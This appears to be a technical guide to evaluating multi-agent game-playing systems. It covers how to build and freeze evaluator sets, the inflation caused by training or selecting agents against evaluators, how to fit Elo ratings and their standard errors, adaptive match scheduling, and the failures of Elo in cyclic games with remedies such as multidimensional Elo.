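The number of cycles is not a reliable sign of variety either. Deng, Xu and colleagues found 177 three-agent cycles in a smaller pool that also covers the 18 types. Since 18 types form 816 triples, deciding each matchup by coin toss would produce 204 cycles on average. The strongest cycle is better evidence, because even its narrowest margin was 37 points over 500 rounds. It links two programs that track how often the opponent plays each move and one that predicts from the opponent's last move.

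One should also check that each evaluator does what its designer intended. Leibo and colleagues ran every candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected those that had not learned the intended behaviour. This catches gross failures, but a fault that appears in one episode in ten has a 35% chance of being missed in 10 episodes and about a 4% chance in 30.

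### How many evaluators, and when to freeze them

No formula gives the right number of evaluators. The football study used 13 for one game, and the rock-paper-scissors benchmarks used 43 and 54. Melting Pot has far fewer test scenarios per game, about four in the first version and about five in the second, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). A reasonable plan is to list the important styles and skill levels and look for one evaluator for each combination, so three styles at four levels would need 12. If the previous section's methods find a complete cluster of strategies, the set should include all of it.

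With a fixed total number of matches, adding evaluators barely reduces the precision of the average score, but it makes the result of each pairing noisier. If the 64 football matches were spread evenly, each player met each evaluator about five times. A player with a 40% chance of beating an evaluator, and no chance of a draw, would still win at least three of five matches almost a third of the time. Such a test can track overall progress, but it cannot reliably show which styles a player struggles against.

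The best time to freeze the set is before the runs it will measure. Someone who picks evaluators after seeing the results may unintentionally keep those that make the new method look good. If strong evaluators do not exist yet, a pilot run can produce them. The measured runs then start from new random weights.

Freezing must cover the whole evaluator, including its network weights, code and settings, and the version of the game. An evaluator may adapt to its opponent during a match, as the program Greenberg does, but it must start every match in the same state. Most of the neural networks in the 54-agent benchmark update their weights as they play. If a network carried those changes into its next match, each agent would face a different opponent.

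### Keeping evaluators out of training

Training an agent against its evaluators can greatly inflate its results. Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent with IMPALA, a standard algorithm, against all 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, and it averaged about 220 points a match. When they instead trained it against 33 programs and tested it on the other 10, it averaged only 120 to 130 points across 50 such splits.

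This changes a comparison in the same paper. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training on the game, averaged 201 points against the 43 programs. It looks slightly worse than the IMPALA agent that had trained against all of them, but well ahead of the IMPALA agents that faced unfamiliar programs. Those agents had fewer opponents to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

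Melting Pot reports a similar problem in two of its games. Some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own reward. In the tests, the group-reward agents scored closer to a random agent, because they had learned only to cooperate and the background bots exploited them.

Agapiou and colleagues place few restrictions on training, as long as researchers do not train on the test scenarios. Because the suite is public, compliance depends only on researchers' honesty. Leibo and colleagues trained agents directly on single test scenarios to estimate the highest possible score. Such agents are useful as reference points, but they should never be included as candidates.

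#### Selecting with the evaluators

Choosing which agents to report by their scores against the evaluators can also inflate results, even if no agent trained against those evaluators. The football study picked the top three players of each population by their Elo against the evaluators and reported that same Elo. Suppose all 16 players are equally good and each wins half of its matches on average, with no draws. Over 64 matches each, their win rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The top three would average about 58%, but only about 50% in a new set of matches.

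This error is too small to explain the large improvement over six weeks, and it affects all the training methods in the study similarly. But it could easily mislead someone comparing two nearly equal methods, especially if one population is larger than the other. Playing new matches after the selection removes the effect of luck but not a real advantage against these particular evaluators, so it is safest to select with one set of evaluators and report results against another.

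The same applies to every choice that depends on test results, such as when to stop training. In the football study, strong players regularly replaced weak ones during training, based only on matches within the population. The final player in the study's videos trained in two generations, and a penalty kept the second generation's play close to that of the best first-generation player. If evaluator results were used to choose that player, they indirectly influenced training.

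#### Shared ancestry

Deng, Xu and colleagues sensibly tuned their neural networks on a separate pool of 19 agents. But those 19 cover the same 18 types as the final 54, so a setting that happens to work well against these types will look good in both pools. Using a separate pool therefore guards more against lucky results than against fitting the networks to familiar kinds of opponents.

The best method still depended on the pool. An actor-critic agent came first with the pool of 19 and a recurrent network with the pool of 54. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding or removing a type cannot explain this difference, since both pools contain the types in nearly equal proportions. The cause is probably the particular variants or how much the networks learned while playing.

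A random split has a similar weakness when some agents are related. In the pool of 43 programs, Greenberg is an extension of Iocaine. If Greenberg is among the 10 programs held out at random, there is a 79% chance that Iocaine is among the 33 used for training. The drop from 220 points to 120–130 might therefore have been larger if Lanctot and colleagues had held out whole families of programs.

For trained agents, ancestry includes the starting weights, earlier checkpoints, demonstration data and any component that several agents share. Whoever builds the set should record these for each evaluator. If every evaluator must use the same motor module, for example because no other module can keep the humanoids upright, the results measure how well a player does against other players that use it, and may not apply to opponents that move differently.

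### How an evaluator set fails

Duplicated styles distort the average. Adding two more rock beginners to the trio in the skill-and-style example changes the checkpoints' scores as follows:

| Checkpoint | Style | One of each beginner | Three rocks, one paper, one scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Scissors | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Rock | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Paper | 0.70 | 0.82 |

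Checkpoint 1 now appears better than checkpoints 2 and 3, although it is the least skilled of the four. In real data, the warning signs are that some evaluators have nearly parallel rows in the payoff matrix and that removing a single group of similar evaluators changes the progress curve a lot.

A large gap in skill between evaluators produces a flat stretch in the curve of average win rate. Suppose the set consists of three beginners with skill 0 and three experts with skill 40. Every agent between skill 16 and skill 24 beats all the beginners and loses to all the experts, so its average win rate stays at 50% even as it improves within that range. The win rates against individual evaluators reveal the problem because they are all close to 0% or 100%.

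The football study exhausted its evaluators after about two weeks of the six, when the best player decisively beat all 13. Liu and colleagues report that improvement also began to slow at about that time, although it did not stop. The players may have been learning more slowly, but the evaluators could also have contributed to the apparent slowdown. A player that wins 98% of its matches will win all 64 in more than a quarter of its tests, and from a perfect record alone we cannot distinguish it from a player that wins 99.5%.

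The pool of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs had not reached this point in 2023. Its two best programs, both more than 20 years old, still ranked above every agent that Lanctot and colleagues trained. The ranking used a score that combines average results with the worst loss to any program in the pool.

### Adding stronger evaluators

The skill-and-style example also shows how a series can continue after its evaluators become too weak to distinguish the agents. The table compares agents of increasing skill against the old beginners and against a new trio with skill 12, with chances of winning limited to between 0 and 1.

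| Skill of the agent | Against the old trio (skill 0) | Against the new trio (skill 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The agents are four skill steps apart, but the gains against the old trio shrink from 0.13 to 0.10 to 0.07 and then to zero. Against the new trio, the last two gains are 0.20 and 0.13. Someone who saw only the column for the old trio would conclude that learning had slowed and stopped.

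The simplest mistake is to add the new evaluators to the old average partway through a run. If the researchers did this between skill 12 and skill 16, the score would fall from 0.93 to 0.85 even though the agent was improving. They should keep the old set unchanged and report the new one as a separate series. They should also store checkpoints throughout training, so that they can extend the new series back to the beginning by having earlier checkpoints play the new evaluators.

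To put both series on one rating scale, the new evaluators should play all of the old ones and a range of stored checkpoints. A few linking matches are not enough in a cyclic game, because a new evaluator may look strong or weak depending on its opponent's style. If the new evaluators beat the old ones every time, the results show that they are stronger but not by how much. It is therefore best to add evaluators before agents can beat all the old ones every time, perhaps when the best agent wins about 90% of its matches against the strongest evaluator.

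The new evaluators should not come from the run they will measure. In the football study, a frozen player from one population could have served as an evaluator for the other two if neither had trained against it. It would have been strong enough, but because it came from the same training method, the set would still have needed opponents with other styles.

Leibo and colleagues expected Melting Pot to improve in this way, with newer learning agents used to build new background populations. Its published scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a comparison to 1 for the best, so a new record would lower the scores of older agents whose play had not changed. Reporting raw results, or scaling them against two permanently fixed reference agents, avoids this problem.

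## Playing the matches and computing Elo ratings

A checkpoint's matches against the evaluators produce a row of win rates, which researchers usually condense into an Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised the system for tournament chess. It gives each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Here Ri and Rj are the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, 400 points to 91% and 800 points to 99%. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

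### Two ways to fit the ratings

The original method updates both players' ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, an agent that beats an opponent with the same rating gains 16 points, and the opponent loses 16.

Ratings computed this way depend on the order of the matches. Suppose agents A and B start with equal ratings and win ten matches each. With K = 32, A finishes about 130 points below B if A's wins all come first, and about 130 points above B if they all come last.

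Giving recent games more weight has some use for human players, because their strength changes. A frozen agent's strength doesn't change, so all its matches should count equally. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle continuously evaluate language models on ten games on the Game Arena platform. It gives the models' fixed strength as the reason for refitting all the ratings together from the stored results.

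Such a batch fit normally uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If agent i beat agent j in wij of their nij matches, the computer maximises the sum of wij × log P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs. A small increase in agent i's rating changes this sum in proportion to i's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum that difference must be zero for every agent:

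sum over j of nij × P(i beats j) = sum over j of wij

The fitted ratings therefore make each agent's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Only the totals have to match, so the predictions for individual opponents can still be wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues prove a version of this result that uses win rates instead of wins, which gives every opponent the same weight however many matches it played.

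### Putting a training run on one scale

With a set of held-out evaluators, the procedure has four steps:

1. Play a round robin among the evaluators, with many matches per pair, and fit their ratings together.
2. Subtract one evaluator's rating from all of them, so that this evaluator sits at zero.
3. Freeze the evaluators' ratings.
4. Have every checkpoint play the same number of matches against each evaluator, and fit only the checkpoint's own rating.

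Freezing prevents new agents from changing old results. Game Arena instead refits all ratings and keeps the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed so that the scale does not drift. When the pool grew from 23 models to 39, the rating of GPT-5.5, one of those 15, still fell from 311 to 284, a drop that would look like forgetting if it appeared in the middle of a training curve.

Setting a different agent to zero does not change the differences between ratings, but if that agent's strength is poorly measured, every other agent's distance from zero is uncertain. In Game Arena's chess ratings, the weakest model is set to zero, and its 95% interval runs from −111 to 78. The football evaluator that moves randomly would probably also be a bad choice, because it loses to almost everyone. An evaluator from the middle of the range, with both wins and losses against the others, is better.

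In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, a board game that the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. He set MoHex's Elo rating to zero, so every other rating measured a distance from perfect play.

Jones played training snapshots against each other instead of using separate evaluators. He saved 2,800 snapshots from about 200 training runs on seven board sizes and played 1,024 matches between each pair on the same board size, about 700 million in all. This took only about 100 GPU-hours because Hex runs very fast on a graphics card. In a slower game, a fixed set of evaluators requires far less computation. Playing 400 checkpoints against 13 evaluators takes 5,200 pairings, while a round robin among the checkpoints takes 79,800.

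The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, from their first improvement over random play until they neared perfect play. Researchers like Elo because it can show this trend, whereas win rates against any single opponent would have stayed near 0% or 100% for much of that range.

Elo ratings can also be computed when some agents haven't played each other. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should beat C 91% of the time, even if the two never met. Game Arena relies on this because it retired six models before some of the newer ones were added, which left 293 of 6,972 combinations of game and model pair unplayed. The fit only requires a chain of matches connecting every agent to every other, with wins in both directions.

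Elo also needs relatively few matches, because it estimates one number per agent instead of one per pair. Among 39 agents there are 741 pairs but only 38 independent rating differences. Fewer matches are enough only if the results between agents are close to transitive, since the fit infers some results from others.

Some games already have rated opponents. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) includes a chess task in which language-model agents play the program Stockfish at settings of 1200, 1800 and 2400 Elo. The gaps between these settings are rather wide. An agent rated 1500 would be expected to score 85% against the weakest setting, 15% against the middle one and less than 1% against the strongest, so a third of its matches would add little information about its rating.

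### A worked example

Suppose three evaluators have ratings of 0, 200 and 400, and a new checkpoint plays 20 matches against each. It wins 17, 12 and 5, for a total of 34. The fit has to find the rating that predicts 34 wins. A rating of 200 predicts 30, which is too few, and a rating of 300 predicts 37, which is too many. The answer is about 257:

| Evaluator's rating | Matches | Actual wins | Wins predicted at 257 |
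|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17 | 16.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Total | 60 | 34 | 34.0 |

A checkpoint that won 11, 12 and 11 would also get 257, because its total is the same, but its results would fit the predictions badly. Any report should therefore include the individual win rates beside the rating.

The standard error of the rating is

174 / √(sum of n × p × (1 − p))

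where n is the number of matches against an evaluator, p is the predicted chance of beating it, and 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. In the example the sum is 20 × (0.151 + 0.243 + 0.212) = 12.1, and the standard error is about 50 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 160 to 355. Two checkpoints measured this way would have to differ by about 140 points before the gap exceeded two standard errors.

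If every match is even, the formula becomes 347 / √n, where n is now the total number of matches. That gives 43 points for 64 matches and 11 points for 1,024. Separating two checkpoints that are 20 points apart takes about 2,400 matches for each checkpoint.

This calculation treats the evaluators' ratings as exact. To include their uncertainty, one can use the bootstrap, which means resampling the match results with replacement, refitting everything, and measuring how much the ratings vary over several hundred repetitions. Plomecka and colleagues use 500. In the procedure above, the resampling should cover the evaluators' round robin as well as the checkpoint's matches. Errors in the evaluators' ratings tend to shift all checkpoints in the same direction, so they affect comparisons between two checkpoints less than they affect a checkpoint's distance from zero.

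Neither method captures the variation between training runs, so a standard error of 10 points does not measure how much the rating would change if the same algorithm were trained again from different random weights.

### Lopsided results

Against a single opponent, the fitted lead depends only on the number of wins and losses. The table shows what 64 matches without draws can establish:

| Wins out of 64 | Fitted lead | Standard error |
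|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 43 |
| 33 | 11 | 43 |
| 62 | 597 | 125 |
| 63 | 720 | 175 |
| 64 | no finite value | – |

When an agent wins about half of its 64 matches, one more win adds 11 points to its rating. Going from 62 to 63 wins adds 123 points, so one lucky match can look like a large improvement from training. If the agent wins all 64, a higher rating always makes the results more probable, so no finite rating fits best.

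A perfect record does give a lower bound on the Elo lead. An agent with less than a 95.4% chance of winning each match would win all 64 less than 5% of the time, so the lead is at least about 530 points, with 95% confidence. A graph could show this accurately with an arrow pointing upwards from 530.

Many programs still give a finite rating because they add a penalty that pulls ratings towards zero. The part of Game Arena's system that chooses matches does this. With its default penalty, two agents with a record of 64 to 0 would be about 618 points apart, less than the 720 points that an unpenalised fit gives for 63 to 1. The rating of an agent that wins every match therefore mostly reflects the strength of the penalty, which anyone who publishes such ratings should state.

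### Draws, sides and teams

The usual way to include draws is to count each as half a win and half a loss, as Plomecka and colleagues do. The fit then works as before, but the standard error formula overestimates the noise. For an agent with 20 wins, 60 draws and 20 losses against an equal opponent, the formula gives a standard error of 35 points, while the spread of the results implies 22. The bootstrap accounts for draws without any adjustment.

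Draws also bring ratings closer together. An agent that wins 20 matches, draws 80 and loses none scores 60%, which gives it a lead of only 70 Elo points. Reporting wins, draws and losses separately is therefore useful in games with many draws.

Many games favour one side. In Dark Hex, a version of Hex with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games on Kaggle's platform. This is equivalent to an advantage of about 82 Elo points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models in Game Arena's table. In ordinary Hex, Jones balanced the advantage by having each agent play black in half of its matches against each opponent and white in the other half. If agents don't play each side equally often, the evaluator can add a constant for the favoured side to the rating difference in the formula and fit it along with the ratings.

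When two models swap seats, Game Arena uses the same random seed for both matches, so each model gets the same cards or starting position once. The two results are therefore related, so the bootstrap should resample them as a pair. Resampling them this way made the intervals about a tenth narrower in poker and in a bargaining game, presumably because much of the luck cancels out.

In the football study, each team consists of two copies of the same agent, so a match gives one result between two agents. If teams mix different agents, the evaluator has to either treat each line-up as a separate agent or assume a rule for combining the members' ratings.

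Team matches are easy to overcount. Game Arena's scheduler compared each member of one team with each member of the other, so it recorded every two-against-two match as four results. This makes standard errors look half their actual size. In simulations of a word game, counting each match once reduced the share of confidently ranked pairs that were in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. It also reduced the share of matches saved from about 80% to 69%, so part of the apparent efficiency came from false confidence.

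### Reporting the best of many agents

The football study selected its top three of 16 players by the same Elo ratings it reported, which biases those three ratings upwards. The size of the bias depends on the ratings' standard error, and therefore on the number of matches.

Liu and colleagues describe the measurement as "playing 64 matches against the evaluation agents", which could mean 64 in total or 64 against each of the 13. Since 64 is not a multiple of 13, a total of 64 would require unequal numbers of matches or randomly drawn opponents. The other reading gives 832 matches per player. If all 16 players were equally strong and every match were even, the bias would be:

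| Meaning of "64 matches" | Standard error | Average inflation of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in total | 43 | 58 |
| 64 per evaluator | 12 | 16 |

The bias is smaller when the players differ in strength, because part of the top three's lead is then real. When the top three win nearly all their matches, the standard error grows and the bias tends to grow with it.

A curve that shows the best rating so far is worse because it rises even when training has stopped working. With a standard error of 43 points, the best of 16 equally strong checkpoints will appear 77 points too strong on average, and the best of 100 will appear 109 points too strong. Between the 16th and 100th checkpoints, the curve will therefore rise by an average of 32 points, which looks like slow but steady progress.

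If there is no budget for new matches after the selection, the population's median rating is safer to report than its maximum.

### Choosing which matches to play

In the formula for the standard error, each match contributes p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a match that one side wins 99% of the time, so one even match contributes about as much as 25 lopsided ones. This suggests choosing pairings as the results come in, so that more of the matches are close to even.

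*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gave an early method with guarantees. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each expected result that matters to the ranking. It runs matches until the intervals show which of two results is larger, then moves to unresolved comparisons. The number of matches needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two results, so half the gap requires about four times as many matches. If two results are exactly equal, no such method is guaranteed to stop, so a practical version needs a limit.

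Game Arena's scheduler applies a similar idea to Elo. For most games the limit is 40 matches per pair, 20 in each seating order. The scheduler runs about every four minutes:

1. It fits ratings for one game to all the results so far.
2. For each pair, it divides the rating difference by its standard error to estimate the probability that the two are in the right order.
3. If this probability is above 95%, it lowers the pair's target. At 98% the target is 78% of the limit, and at 99% it is 49%.
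4. It requests more matches for the pairs that are below their targets.

Across 39 models and ten games, the platform played 147,015 of the 384,200 matches that the limits allowed for the same pairs. This cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their limit, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Double counting of team matches exaggerates the saving in two games, but the other eight games saved 61.9% of their matches, close to the overall 61.7%.

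To test whether playing fewer games reduced accuracy, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played a complete round robin of 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly put 97.9% of pairs in that order.

The scheduler did not make the ratings themselves more accurate. They typically differed from the full tournament's ratings by 36 points with the scheduler and 34 when matches were spread evenly. Extra matches between agents of similar strength help to rank them, but a training curve also depends on the size of the gaps between ratings.

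The rating method can matter as well. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared methods by how quickly their rankings approached a correct one. In each round, an algorithm picked a task and two agents, saw both scores, and updated its ranking. For Elo, the higher score counted as a win. The experiments used artificial data and simulated scores based on the results of eight agents on 57 Atari games.

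Elo with a batch fit was reliable on both. On the Atari data, its average error for the top three places was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, which searches for the ranking that disagrees least with the individual comparisons. This test probably favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, because the Atari data have no known correct ranking and Lanctot and colleagues used the one that disagreed least with the rankings from the separate games, which is close to what that method optimises. The Elo versions picked tasks and agents at random, so the results support Elo for ranking agents from few samples but do not test it with adaptive scheduling.

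Adaptive scheduling has a more serious drawback for tracking a training run, because the choice of matches can change the rating. In the worked example, the agent's rating would be 301 based only on its results against the weakest evaluator, 270 against the middle one, and 209 against the strongest. With 20 matches each, these differences could be noise. But if the same win rates held over thousands of matches, playing more matches against the strongest evaluator would pull the rating down towards 209, even though the agent had not changed.

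Plomecka and colleagues found this effect when they simulated adding each model to the pool as if it were new. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their ratings from the full data. Their strength relative to other models varied from game to game, so no single rating fitted all their results. The scheduler had also concentrated on close matchups. In a cyclic game, an agent's apparent strength similarly varies from opponent to opponent.

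A scheduler that favours close matches would also give a learner stronger opponents as it improved, which could change the shape of its Elo curve. The simplest fix is to have every checkpoint play the same number of matches against every evaluator. If that requires too many matches, an evaluation can play extra matches only where results are close, but fit the rating to win rates with each evaluator weighted equally, as in the condition that Balduzzi and colleagues prove. The extra matches then reduce noise and hardly affect what the rating measures, as long as every evaluator still plays enough matches for a usable win rate.

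## When Elo ratings predict match results wrongly

Elo ratings reproduce each agent's total wins but can still mispredict every matchup. For example, players who always choose rock, always choose paper or always choose scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

### The zero-loop condition

A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) Elo points, which allows results to be compared with ratings. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A win rate of 64% is a lead of 100 points, 76% is 200 and 85% is 300.

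If ratings explain the results, A's lead over B is RA − RB, B's lead over C is RB − RC, and C's lead over A is RC − RA. These add up to zero, since each rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds. Elo ratings can reproduce a payoff matrix exactly if, and only if, the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of three agents:

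log(pAB / pBA) + log(pBC / pCB) + log(pCA / pAC) = 0

Suppose A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 76%, and C beats A in 64%. In Elo, these win rates correspond to rating leads of 300, 200 and 100 points. Rating differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 600, so no set of ratings can produce these results.

Ratings can still capture part of them. Give each agent its average lead over everyone in the pool, counting a lead of zero over itself. A gets (0 + 300 − 100) / 3 = 67 points, and B and C get −33 each. Whatever the rating differences leave unexplained is the cyclic part:

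| Pair | Observed lead | Rating difference | Cyclic part | Win rate predicted from ratings | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 | 64% | 85% |
| B over C | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% | 76% |
| C over A | 100 | −100 | 200 | 36% | 64% |

With three agents, the cyclic part is the loop total divided equally among the pairs. A gains 200 points from it against B and loses 200 against C, so averaging over opponents removes it. Separating the ratings from the cyclic part is called the Hodge decomposition, and it is unique for any number of agents. Thirteen evaluators form 78 pairs, but their ratings have only 12 independent differences. The cyclic part can vary in the other 66 dimensions, which Elo ratings cannot represent.

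*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, fits ratings to the leads by least squares, which gives these same averages when every pair has played. The more common maximum-likelihood fit instead matches each agent's predicted total wins to its actual total, and puts A about 70 points above B and 77 above C. Least squares needs some adjustment when one agent wins every game against another, because a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds.

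When a pool fails the loop condition, its ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet in the example, the other two results put A 500 points above C. If A and C meet but B plays only A, then A is 100 points below C. Hamilton and colleagues prove that for every payoff matrix that fails the condition, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

They also propose measuring how much this matters with the ratio (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part). A value above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. The three agents above score about 1.8. In simulations with three players, the measure took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, although it showed much earlier which part was larger.

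### Three Go programs and a rating with a style

The three Go programs that form a cycle fail the loop condition badly. The value-network version of AlphaGo leads the policy-network version by 147 points and Zen leads the value-network version by 70, while the policy-network version's lead over Zen is infinite because it won every game. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo to eight programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen, and then looked at these three:

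| Match | Measured | Elo | mElo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network version beats policy-network version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy-network version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value-network version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Counting only the games among these programs, the policy-network version has the best average because it won every game against Zen, so a method that matches total wins tends to rank it first. That ranking implies that the policy-network version should beat the value-network version, but the value-network version won 70% of their games.

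The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduce as a remedy. It gives each agent a style vector, a short list of numbers, as well as a rating. In the simplest version, mElo2, agent i has two style numbers, xi and yi, and

log-odds of i beating j = ri − rj + xi·yj − yi·xj

where the ratings are in units of 174 Elo points. One can picture each style vector as an arrow on a page. The style term is zero if two arrows point the same way. It favours i if j's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's, and j if it lies less than half a turn clockwise. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore behave like rock, paper and scissors. If each has a length of about 1.15, the term adds 200 points for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, which is exactly the cyclic part in the first example. Longer vectors, with four or more numbers,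 can represent more complicated patterns.

Across all eight Go programs, the typical error in a predicted win rate fell from about 11 percentage points with Elo to 5 with mElo2. This comparison favors mElo2, which uses 24 numbers to fit the win rates of 28 pairs and would fit almost any set of results fairly closely. Balduzzi and colleagues report no test on held-out games between these programs.

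*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) explains why mElo often does worse than Elo in practice. In the original update rule, the change in one agent's style vector is proportional to the length of its opponent's, so the vectors can grow out of control or shrink to zero. In the guide's example, one of two players wins 60% of the games, but with a high learning rate of 0.9, both vectors shrink towards zero and the prediction drifts to 50%. Dividing each step by a measure of the vectors' combined length prevents this.

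The guide also advises starting from random vectors, because agents that all start with the same vector can never develop more than a two-dimensional range of styles. With random starts, two fits of the same results may produce quite different vectors but the same predictions, so anyone checking whether mElo has worked should compare predicted win rates rather than vectors. The match schedule also matters, because playing a single opponent, however often, determines an agent's style in only one direction.

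*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts competitors into categories, such as 3 or 9, and learns how much better or worse each category does against each of the others than Elo predicts. This method, Elo-RCC, identified the stronger side of a matchup more accurately than Elo and mElo2. Since each competitor needs only a rating and a category, it may also need fewer matches than a method that learns a long style vector for each competitor. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses one Bayesian model to estimate both score differences and a cyclic part.

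### Errors without a cycle

Elo can also fail when the agents form no cycle at all, because it assumes that A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Bertrand and colleagues call a game additive if leads add up like this, and they show that a game can be fully transitive without being additive. In one case of their three-player example, A beats both of the others 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time:

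| Match | True win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 39% |
| A beats C | 55% | 71% |
| B beats C | 95% | 79% |

Head-to-head results order the players A, B, C, but Elo rates B 77 points above A. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ranks players by their average win rate if every pair plays equally often, and B averages 70% against its two opponents while A averages 55%. In games of this form, Elo reverses A and B whenever B's margin above 50% against C is more than three times A's margin against each opponent. Elo wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A, even if B arguably deserves first place for winning more games.

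*VGC-Bench* reports a similar result in practice. In one set of 100-game matches, the player labelled SH beat DO in all 100 games, and DO beat MBP in 67. Winning all 100 games implies a lead of at least about 600 Elo points, with 95% confidence. DO's lead over MBP adds another 123, so Elo predicts that SH would win more than 98% of its games against MBP, but SH won only 60 of 100.

Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

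log-odds of i beating j = vi × vj × (ui − uj)

If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and the consistencies affect by how much. In the example, strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.10, 2.47 and 1, reproduce all three win rates. A has a low consistency because it is only a slight favourite even against C, the weakest player. Six numbers can easily fit three results, though, so this shows only that the formula can represent such a game.

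The same formula can describe a cycle if some of the consistencies are negative. With one strength and one consistency per player, it can represent a ranking or a cycle, but a mixture of the two requires more pairs of these numbers. Bertrand and colleagues tested this on artificial games by hiding 20% of the matchups and predicting them from the rest. When the game was half Elo and half cyclic, Elo's typical error was 19 percentage points. Using one pair of numbers per player reduced the error only to 18 points, while using two pairs reduced it to 5.

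In the same test, the published table lists identical errors for mElo and another method in every column. It also shows an error for mElo on the pure Elo game, which mElo should fit almost perfectly because it includes Elo ratings. The mElo row is probably a mistake, so the table is poor evidence that the new method beats mElo. On payoff matrices from real games, the improvement over Elo was largest in Blotto and Kuhn poker, which are strongly cyclic. In Connect Four, extra numbers did not improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

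In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct transitive games in which the transitive part found by mElo, or by Bertrand and colleagues' method, puts some players in the wrong order. They instead compress the win margins before fitting Elo, so that a 55% win counts almost as much as a 95% win, and undo the compression afterwards. With enough compression, this always preserves the order in a transitive game without ties, because a rating based on wins of nearly equal size depends mostly on how many opponents a player beats. In the example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none.

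The method suits payoff matrices that are known precisely. When each pair plays only a few matches, it would give a lucky 11–9 result almost as much weight as a real 19–1 advantage.

### Why Elo often predicts better than richer models

These failures do not make Elo a bad predictor in general. Tang and colleagues tested its underlying assumption on eight sets of results: games between people in chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis, Scrabble and Renju (a board game), matchups between types of Hearthstone deck, and human votes between language models on the Chatbot Arena website. They fitted ratings to half of the games and new Elo ratings to the other half, then tested whether adding the first ratings improved predictions for the second half. If Elo's model is true, they should not help, because the new ratings already contain all the relevant information. For Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, this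 version of the test found no improvement, and the researchers replaced the extra ratings with numbers describing style.

Elo's model failed on all eight, but we can infer little from this about the size of the errors, because with nearly 13 million Go games even a tiny deviation is detectable. People also improve and decline, which breaks a model with fixed ratings even if their results contain no cycles, a problem that frozen agents don't have.

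The same study compared how well several methods predicted each game from the games before it. The table shows each method's average log loss. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.6931. Elo2k is a method related to mElo that here gives each player eight numbers. The pairwise method uses only the two players' previous results against each other.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
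|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
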